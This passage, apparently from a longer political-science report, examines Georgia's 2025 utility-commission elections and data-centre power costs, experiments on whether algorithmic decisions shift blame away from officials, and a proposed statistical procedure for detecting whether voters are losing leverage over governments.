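Georgia is one of ten states where voters elect the body that regulates electricity prices, according to Grist's *Georgia's PSC elections have become a referendum on energy prices*. Its Public Service Commission has five members, all Republicans in 2025. It would score close to the maximum on a clarity index adapted to such bodies. The commission approves Georgia Power's new power plants and decides how much of the cost each group of customers pays. It doesn't decide where technology companies build data centres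 or what tax breaks they get.

The commission had approved six increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026). Durand (2026), in *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers' power bills*, puts the total increase at 40 per cent and attributes 25 per cent to two new nuclear reactors, which cost more than twice their original budget. AI was therefore not the main cause. Durand campaigns against making households pay for data centres, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the reactors' share.

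AI demand mattered more for future bills than for past ones. In 2025 Georgia Power was asking to add 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity in five years, largely for data centres. That is roughly the output of ten reactors. Voters that November knew how their bills had changed, but could only guess how much data centres would add.

Both Republican incumbents on the ballot lost. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025) gives Alicia Johnson 980,470 votes to Tim Echols's 582,400, and Peter Hubbard 982,156 to Fitz Johnson's 578,474. The Democrats won almost 63 per cent of the vote in both races, in a state that Donald Trump had won a year earlier.

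### How much data centres contributed

The Democrats' slogan was "My power bill is too high". In Bisnow's *Data centers may have partially influenced Democrat PSC wins*, the political scientist Charles Bullock named utility costs as the main factor and said that concern about data centres had probably played a role. Tammy Greer, another political scientist, concluded in Grist's *In Georgia, power bills beat out party politics* that voters had cared more about bills and data centres than about party, because strongly Republican counties had voted for Democrats.

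Differences in turnout could have flipped those counties even if no voters switched parties. Only about 1.6 million people voted, compared with more than 5 million in 2024, when Kamala Harris won about 2.55 million votes in Georgia and Trump about 2.66 million. The winning Democrats' votes equal 38 per cent of Harris's total, while the losing Republicans' equal 22 per cent of Trump's. If those percentages of Harris and Trump voters had turned out and voted for the same party again, the result would have been the same landslide. Castanet's *Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* reports that Republicans also pointed to turnout, calling the result a fluke because city elections had drawn Democrats to the polls in Atlanta and elsewhere.

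Some voters did switch. Rocha (2026) interviewed one of them, Nancy Lubeck, for *Georgia utility commission races test party loyalty after recent power bill hikes*. Lubeck, a lifelong Republican, was fighting a proposed data centre near her home. She had voted for both Democrats because of the rate increases, and planned to vote Democratic for the commission again and Republican for most other offices. Even in her case, it is hard to separate the effect of the data centre from that of the bills.

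The county results do little to explain the Democrats' gains. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *By the numbers* (2025) shows that the Democrats did better than Harris in all but two of the state's 159 counties. Disputes over particular data centres can't explain such widespread gains, but higher bills or a difference in turnout could.

The available polling was conducted eleven months after the election. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in October and found that 61 per cent opposed building more data centres for AI, including 47 per cent of Republicans. Opponents' main concerns were the environment, the quality of life nearby, and the use of water and electricity. Opposition extended well beyond the Democratic Party, but the poll does not show how people had voted in the election.

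The commission elections of November 2026 are a better test of whether the earlier result was a fluke, because they coincided with the midterms. Hubbard won again, and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won the party a third seat. But Democrats also won the state's main races that day, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026), so the party's popularity could explain much of the result.

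Researchers could separate these causes with local election results. Where many people voted like Lubeck, the Democrats running for the commission should have done better than the party's candidate for governor. If data centres were the reason, this gap should be wider near proposed sites. If it was 5 points near those sites and 2 points in otherwise similar places, data centres would account for about 3 points of the gap near the sites. To test the effect of bills, researchers could compare Georgia Power's customers with customers of electricity cooperatives, who also vote for the commission even though it generally doesn't set their rates.

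### What the commission did next

In December 2025, after the election but before the winners took office, the five Republicans unanimously approved Georgia Power's 10,000-megawatt expansion, most of it using natural gas. Two of the five had just lost their seats but still voted on the decision likely to have the biggest influence on future bills.

Hubbard and Alicia Johnson were a two-member minority on the commission throughout 2026. Georgia Power froze its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer, possibly in response to angry voters. The commission had agreed to the freeze in mid-2025, before any incumbent lost, so the threat of defeat may have influenced it, but the defeats themselves did not. The freeze also protected the company's profits, which Hubbard considers too high.

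Whether households were paying for data centres remained in dispute. Durand says that households began paying fuel costs for gas plants serving data centres on 1 June. Doyle (2026), who runs an energy advocacy group, argues in *Georgia maximizes data center growth, protects consumers and freezes rates* that the state's regulation prevents such costs from shifting to households. In 2025 the commission adopted a rule meant to make data centres pay, but Hubbard objects that it came after many contracts and that the commission can change it at 30 days' notice.

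Georgia Power says that a contract to supply an OpenAI data centre will put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill. The bill could still rise, for example from $170 to $175 instead of to $190. Voters would see the $5 increase but have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have been $20. They can't check the contract, because the public got only a summary after its approval, as Grist's *Democrats take control of Georgia's powerful utility regulator* reports.

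The Democrats' majority begins in January 2027. Hubbard wants closer scrutiny of Georgia Power's forecasts and hearings on why bills are high. But the next full review of the company's rates isn't due until 2028, so the effect on bills will take time. According to Grist, Alabama's lawmakers have overhauled their own commission to protect its Republican members from a similar defeat.

### Whether an algorithm deflects blame

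One possible reason for the weak reaction to the benefit scandals is that people blame officials less when a computer is involved in the decision. Experiments give mixed support for this.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans to read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first two samples, with 2,765 people in total, following the algorithm increased blame of the judge by 9 per cent of the scale. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

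Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Many seem to have thought that a judge who followed the software had failed to do the job. The algorithm's advice also didn't change how likely they were to vote for the judge.

In an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*) found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. After years of news about the benefits scandal, the Dutch may be unusually unwilling to accept blaming an algorithm as an excuse. Respondents assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when it had obtained it from outside. The department developed Robodebt itself, so a government that bought such a system from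 a company might be blamed less.

By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025), a study of 1,098 citizens in China, found that they blamed the authorities less for errors that AI had made or helped to make. The type of error and the political system both differed from those in the Dutch study, so it isn't clear which explains the opposite result.

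These experiments leave out the hardest part of the real cases, which was finding out what went wrong and who decided it. Respondents learn both within a minute, whereas Dutch parents and Australian benefit claimants needed years, several inquiries and a number of court cases. If using an algorithm protects a government from voters, it may do so by delaying that discovery, which no experiment of this kind would detect.

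### Comparing the elections

The three cases include four elections that could have punished the original decision makers:

| Election | People directly affected | When officials or courts confirmed the wrong | Main competing issues | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, March 2021 | About 26,000 parents, by estimates at the time | Over a year before, in full three months before | The pandemic | Gained two seats |
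| Australia, May 2019 | About 433,000 by the scheme's end | Six months after | Taxes, climate policy | Won |
| Australia, May 2022 | The same people | Two and a half years before | Living costs, climate policy, Morrison himself | Lost |
| Georgia, November 2025 | Nearly 3 million Georgia Power customers | No ruling, but bills came monthly | Few in this contest | Lost |

Timing doesn't explain the pattern. Dutch voters had a damning official report three months before they voted, and the governing parties still gained seats. Clarity of responsibility fits the pattern a little better, since it was lowest in the Netherlands and highest in Georgia. But in 2019 Australian voters could see fairly easily which government ran Robodebt, and they re-elected it.

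The number of people affected looks more important. A Dutch parliamentary seat took about 70,000 votes in 2021. Even if all 26,000 parents had a partner and every couple had stopped voting for the government, it would have lost less than one seat. Any larger loss depended on other voters caring about an injustice to strangers, and people who don't claim benefits may misjudge what it is like. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, which found that non-claimants overestimate how far benefit recipients trust AI to make decisions about them.

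Georgians could also vote on electricity alone, whereas a Dutch voter who was appalled by the scandal but trusted Rutte on the pandemic had one vote to express both opinions. Environmental groups also helped Georgia's voters connect their bills to the commission. They spent more than $3 million on the 2025 campaign, largely because they opposed fossil fuels. Few groups have both that much money and a reason to spend it campaigning for people who owe the government money.

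We can't tell from four elections which of these differences mattered, because Georgia differs from the other cases in nearly all of them. The cases are also famous. Journalists, courts or MPs had to expose both benefit scandals before anyone could study how voters reacted, so a list of scandals leaves out every system whose errors nobody has found. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often governments escape punishment for automated decisions, and they probably make discovery look more common than it is.

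Comparing places within one country would avoid some of these problems. For Robodebt, researchers could test whether the Coalition did worse in 2019 in electorates with more debts per voter but similar numbers of people on benefits. But the effect could easily be too small to find. If a tenth of the people with debts switched to Labor, one more debt per 100 voters would lower the Coalition's share by 0.1 points. With 151 electorates, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points if swings vary by 3 points and debts by one per 100 voters. Researchers would probably miss the effect unless the debts had also changed the votes of many people who didn't owe anything.

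## Working out whether a loss of leverage would show in the measures

A government gains from governing better only if its efforts change results, results change votes, and votes change who holds office. Roughly,

gain in the chance of re-election = effect of effort on results × effect of results on votes × effect of votes on the chance of re-election

Suppose a reform raises growth by 1 point, each point of growth adds 2 points to the government's lead, and each point of the lead raises its chance of re-election by 6 percentage points. The reform then raises the government's chance of re-election by 12 percentage points. If firms or foreign markets cancel out half of the reform's effect on growth, it raises that chance by only 6. Voters still reward each point of growth with 2 points of lead, so the measured economic vote would be the same as before.

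The economic vote measures only the middle term, and the turnover rate doesn't measure any of the three.

### How the measures should move in five situations

The table shows how each measure should change, starting from a country where voters judge governments by results those governments largely control. The clarity gap is how much the economic vote, estimated from perceptions, differs between governments with high and low clarity of responsibility.

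| Situation | Turnover | Economic vote from GDP | Economic vote from perceptions | Clarity gap | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters discount outcomes they think governments do not control | About the same | Falls | Steady or falls | Steady or narrows | Steady or falls |
| Voters punish governments for those outcomes anyway | About the same on average, higher in slumps | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls in close contests as luck matters more |
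| Governments change but policy does not | Steady or rises | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Incumbents become harder to remove | Falls | Steady or falls | Steady | Steady | Usually falls |
| Growth ceases to track household welfare | About the same | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady, if perceptions follow living standards |

Turnover can stay high while voters lose leverage if they punish governments for bad luck, or if new governments keep the old policies. The economic vote, measured with GDP, can fall without any loss of leverage if voters discount the effects of world economic conditions, or if GDP no longer reflects households' living standards.

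### Falls that need not be losses

Voters can discount outside influences in two ways, with different effects on leverage. They can subtract the growth their country shares with others, which leaves the reward for the government's own contribution intact. Or they can give all growth less weight, as the signal formula recommends, but this also reduces the reward for growth the government produced.

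Surveys can help show whether voters subtract growth abroad from growth at home or give all growth less weight. Growth abroad is the same for everyone interviewed in a given month, so subtracting it shifts every respondent's judgement equally. The difference in votes between people who think the economy has improved and people who think it has got worse doesn't change. If voters instead give all growth less weight, that difference shrinks. An economic vote that falls when measured with GDP but holds steady when measured with perceptions is therefore more consistent with subtraction.

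The clarity gap also narrows when voters give growth less weight. If a worse view of the economy lowers support for a single-party government by 6 points and for a coalition by 2, halving both effects to 3 and 1 reduces the gap from 4 points to 2. A researcher might wrongly conclude that voters had become less able to tell who was in charge.

Voters can also be wrong about what governments control. If they believe that AI companies alone decide how many people have jobs, they may excuse a government that could have used taxes or regulation to change the outcome. That government could still improve results but would have lost much of its electoral reason to try. To recognize this loss of leverage, a researcher needs separate evidence of what the government could have done.

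The economic vote measured with GDP should also fall if growth stops reaching households. Suppose each point of growth in household income adds 0.8 points to the incumbent's vote, and a point of GDP growth used to bring a point of income growth. If it now brings only a quarter of a point, the coefficient on GDP falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even though voters respond to their incomes exactly as before. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, in which GDP keeps growing while the economy serves human needs less and less.

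A steady economic vote measured from voters' perceptions of the economy is reassuring only if those perceptions don't just reflect party loyalty. Researchers should check whether average opinion of the economy rises and falls with the median household's real income.

### Losses that turnover would miss

When voters punish governments for luck, larger shocks can reduce leverage without changing the rate of defeat or the economic vote. In the earlier example of an even contest in which voters count all growth, a government that added a point of growth raised its chance of re-election from 50 to 61 per cent. If the standard deviation of growth due to luck were 1 point instead of 3, the same extra point would raise that chance to 67 per cent. In both cases, half of governments lose and the economic vote is 2 points of vote share per point of growth.

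The measures could look even better if governments changed but policy didn't. Turnover could rise, and the economic vote would stay strong as long as voters still believed the next government could do better. Evidence from close elections suggests this was not the general pattern up to 2018, since performance improved on average after an incumbent's defeat.

Unchanged policy isn't always a sign that voters have lost leverage, since both parties may already have adopted what voters want. It would be more worrying if a new government tried to change the policy and was stopped by someone it couldn't overrule, or if no major party offered a policy that most voters wanted.

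### When incumbents become harder to remove

Turnover is most useful for detecting governments that have protected themselves from defeat. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, point out that leaders ban parties, control the media and put loyalists in charge of elections largely to win. If such methods were spreading and working, incumbents should be losing less often. Little and Meng found that incumbent parties' loss rate rose between 1980 and 2000 and had no obvious trend from then until 2020.

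The democracy scores of V-Dem and Freedom House, which rely on experts' judgements, fell modestly over the last decade of that period. Little and Meng suggest that news coverage of threats to democracy may have made the experts stricter. They also consider whether leaders have switched to subtler methods, which simple counts don't detect.

Knutsen, Marquardt and other members of the V-Dem project (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, arguing that leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually instead of stuffing ballot boxes. They tested for growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts and found no evidence of it, but they acknowledge that their statistical model probably couldn't correct for it if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time. Little and Meng say in their rejoinder, *What We Do and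 Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that none of the replies disputes their finding on electoral competition.

This finding is good evidence against a large, worldwide fall in incumbent defeats. But turnover could also stay flat if governments generally became less popular and better protected at the same time. Suppose a government is 4 points behind, and the change in the margin by election day has a standard deviation of 6 points. It has a 75 per cent chance of losing. Friendly broadcasters and redrawn districts worth 4 points would cut that to 50 per cent, the same as for an unprotected government that is level with its opponents.

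Control of the media could also reduce the economic vote as measured with GDP, while leaving it steady as measured with voters' perceptions of the economy, because fewer voters would hear about a slump.

Attempts to evade term limits can provide an earlier warning. According to Little and Meng, leaders reached their term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. All the attempts were in authoritarian or partly democratic countries, so this warning may be of little use in an established democracy.

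### V-Dem's vertical accountability index

V-Dem publishes a vertical accountability index, whose name suggests that it measures what we are looking for. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova 2020) defines vertical accountability as the ability of a country's people to hold the government accountable through elections and political parties. Separate indices cover horizontal accountability, through courts, legislatures and other oversight bodies, and diagonal accountability, through the media and civil society.

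The version that V-Dem (2026) describes has 17 components:

| Part of the index | What it includes | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Whether the country holds them, whether they are multiparty, free and fair, intimidation, irregularities, the voter register, and the independence and capacity of the election authority | 8 |
| Choice of the executive | How the head of state and head of government get office, and their relative power | 5 |
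| Parties | Bans, barriers to forming parties, and the opposition's independence from the government | 3 |
| Suffrage | The share of the population with the right to vote | 1 |

Experts rate most of the items on elections and parties. A statistical model then treats vertical accountability as a hidden quantity that tends to raise or lower the components together, and estimates each country's level from the pattern in those components. Countries without elections score lower than countries with them.

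This index should clearly fall in only one of the table's five situations, when incumbents become harder to remove. It can fall before any election result changes, and much earlier than turnover. For example, Latinoamérica21's *Voting Is No Longer Enough* reports that election authorities have lost independence from the executive in 25 countries, and that government intimidation affects elections in 21. Both are components of the index.

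V-Dem's vertical accountability index doesn't include whether incumbents lose, how voters respond to results or what new governments do. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists turnover separately. It also lists a measure of whether parties have distinct platforms, which would help to show whether voters have a real choice, but that isn't in the index either.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures constraints on the government but not limits on what it can achieve. As with the clarity index, a country could therefore score very well even if its ministers could no longer change what AI systems did in public offices.

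Lührmann and colleagues tested their overall accountability index against infant mortality and found fewer infant deaths where accountability was higher, after controlling for other differences. They found similar results for each type of accountability. This suggests that the indices measure something important, but their large changes since 1900 mostly follow the spread and retreat of democracy, so the test is much less informative about a country where elections continue but lose their effect.

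The election indicators can also be out of date. V-Dem reports that the United States' score on the broader liberal democracy index fell by 24 per cent in 2025, and its rank from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The country's election-specific indicators didn't change, because V-Dem evaluates them only in national election years. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls American elections largely unaffected "for now". The November 2026 midterms give V-Dem's experts a new election to judge, though not a presidential one.

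### How long turnover data take to answer

To detect a change in the defeat rate, a researcher needs roughly this many elections in each of two periods:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

p is the defeat rate in the first period and q the rate in the second. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 50 to 35 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 166.

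The OECD has 38 members. If each chooses its government about once every four years, that makes about 9.5 elections a year, and it takes 17 and a half years to collect 166 of them. A researcher who compared the period up to late 2026 with an equally long one afterwards would have an answer in 2044, with a one in five chance of having missed a real fall. The wait depends heavily on the size of the change:

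| Fall in the defeat rate | Elections in each period | Years for each period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 36 | 4 |
| 50% to 35% | 166 | 17.5 |
| 50% to 40% | 384 | 40 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 | 164 |

A 15-point fall confined to a third of the countries would lower the average by only 5 points, so it belongs in the last row. Using a longer history for the first period has limited benefit. Even if researchers knew the old rate exactly, they would still need about 79 new elections, or more than eight years of data, to detect a fall to 35 per cent.

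Including the rest of the world would raise the number of elections to 40 a year, so collecting 166 would take only about four years. But many of the extra elections are ones the government would never allow itself to lose, and they would dilute any change that affected only established democracies.

All these figures are optimistic because they treat elections as independent. A recession or a jump in oil prices can hurt governments in many countries at once, so ten elections in the same year contain less information than ten unrelated ones. To allow for this, multiply the number of elections by

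1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of elections that share a shock and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.1 and each shock affects one year's 9.5 elections, the multiplier is 1.85. The researcher then needs about 308 elections per period, or 32 years. If each shock lasts for three years, the multiplier is 3.75 and the wait is 66 years.

Common shocks can also make the defeat rate fall without any loss of leverage. If the 74 per cent defeat rate in Levitsky's count became the baseline, about 60 elections in each period would be enough to detect a return to 50 per cent, but that fall might only be due to lower inflation.

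Even a real fall in the defeat rate to 35 per cent might only slightly weaken a government's incentive to win votes by governing well. Suppose an evenly matched government gains an unfair advantage of 2.3 points in a country where the lead shifts with a standard deviation of 6 points. Its chance of defeat falls from 50 to 35 per cent. An extra point of lead used to raise its chance of re-election by 6.6 percentage points and now raises it by 6.2. The incentive is 7 per cent weaker, and the change in turnover that goes with it could take decades to detect.

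### A procedure for monitoring leverage

It makes more sense to measure each step from effort to re-election, and to decide beforehand what results would count as a loss of leverage. The procedure below is for a group of countries such as the OECD members.

1. **Fix the rules.** Publish the list of countries, the definition of a defeat, the baseline period and the thresholds in the table below. The simplest definition of a defeat is that the party of the head of government loses that office. The baseline should include good and bad years, so 2005 to 2025 would be better than 2020 to 2025.
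2. **Record turnover.** Record the change in the governing parties' vote as well, and compare it with the normal cost of ruling.
3. **Estimate the economic vote from perceptions and from GDP.** Survey about 2,000 people in each country every year, and interview the same people again where possible. After each election, relate the government's vote to GDP growth and to growth in the median household's real income. Adjust for coalitions.
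4. **Measure relative performance.** Add growth in comparison countries chosen in advance, and estimate how much foreign growth passes through to the home economy.
5. **Ask about attribution.** Ask people how much each of several possible causes has affected jobs and prices. The list should include the national government, foreign governments, large international companies, AI systems used by companies and AI systems used by public offices. Then ask how much the national government could have changed the result.
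6. **Follow policy after each turnover.** List five to ten promises that distinguish the new government from the old one, and check after two years whether it has carried them out. Count a promise only if practice has changed, since passing a law on benefits doesn't help anyone if the payment system ignores it. Where a promise failed, record whether the government tried and who or what stopped it.

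Offering AI as an answer to the attribution questions may itself draw blame away from the government, so researchers should test for this by leaving the two AI items off a random half of the questionnaires. With 1,000 people in each half, and answers on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 3, they could measure the effect on blame of the government to within about a quarter of a point.

Steps 3 and 4 also make it possible to estimate the re-election reward, meaning how much an extra point of relative growth improves a government's chances in an evenly matched election. In percentage points, this is about

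40 × b / s

where b is the effect of a point of relative growth on the lead, and s is the standard deviation of everything else that affects the lead, including luck. In the earlier example of larger shocks, b is 2 and s rises from 4.5 to 7.2, so the reward falls from about 18 points to 11. Researchers should make the same calculation with household income, and use the larger of the two rewards in case GDP has become a poor guide to living standards.

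The joint patterns would then count as follows, with each figure compared to its baseline:

| Verdict | Promises carried out | Re-election reward | Turnover and V-Dem's vertical index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: governments cannot deliver | Less than half, mostly because of obstacles outside the government's control | Any value | Any value |
| Loss: better results no longer help governments much | Any value | Less than half | Any value |
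| Loss: incumbents have protected themselves | Any value | Any value | Both fall |
| Evidence against a loss | At least four fifths | At least four fifths | Index steady, whatever happens to turnover |

Any other pattern leaves the question open. A fall in the reward from 18 points to 11, for example, is a real weakening but doesn't reach the threshold for a loss. A fall in turnover or in the economic vote from GDP is never enough by itself to show a loss. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but publishing them is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever ones fit the data.

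Requiring a joint pattern for the third kind of loss also reduces the false alarms that come from testing several indicators separately.

The attribution answers help explain a loss of leverage but don't show whether one has occurred. Suppose the re-election reward has fallen by more than half and most people say the government couldn't have changed the result. If new governments are still carrying out their promises, voters may be excusing governments that could have done more, and better information might restore some leverage. If governments are also failing to carry out their promises, voters are probably right, and telling them to blame the government would only increase turnover.

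Researchers should be able to detect a loss of leverage much sooner by following promises than by counting defeats. If half of the OECD's 9.5 elections a year produce a turnover, and researchers follow an average of 7.5 promises for each, they get about 36 promises a year. Suppose the share that governments carry out falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Detecting this takes about 39 promises in each period if their results are independent, or about 90 if results within the same government have a correlation of 0.2. Collecting 90 takes two and a half years of new governments, plus two years for the last of them to act. Researchers can reconstruct the baseline from old manifestos and budgets. A world recession could stop many governments from keeping their promises at the same time, so five years is a minimum.

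This part of the procedure doesn't work if governments stop losing elections. AI could improve public services enough to keep voters content and governments in office, which would leave no turnovers to follow. Researchers would instead have to check whether sitting governments change a policy after public opinion turns against it. This is weaker evidence, because governments also influence public opinion.

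Parties may also stop making promises they expect to be unable to keep. A new government that makes two cautious promises and keeps both would score 100 per cent, even if its predecessors had made ten and kept six. Researchers should therefore count the distinctive promises parties make and compare those promises with polls on what voters want. Parties' proposals on AI and work already differ from what voters say in polls that they want.
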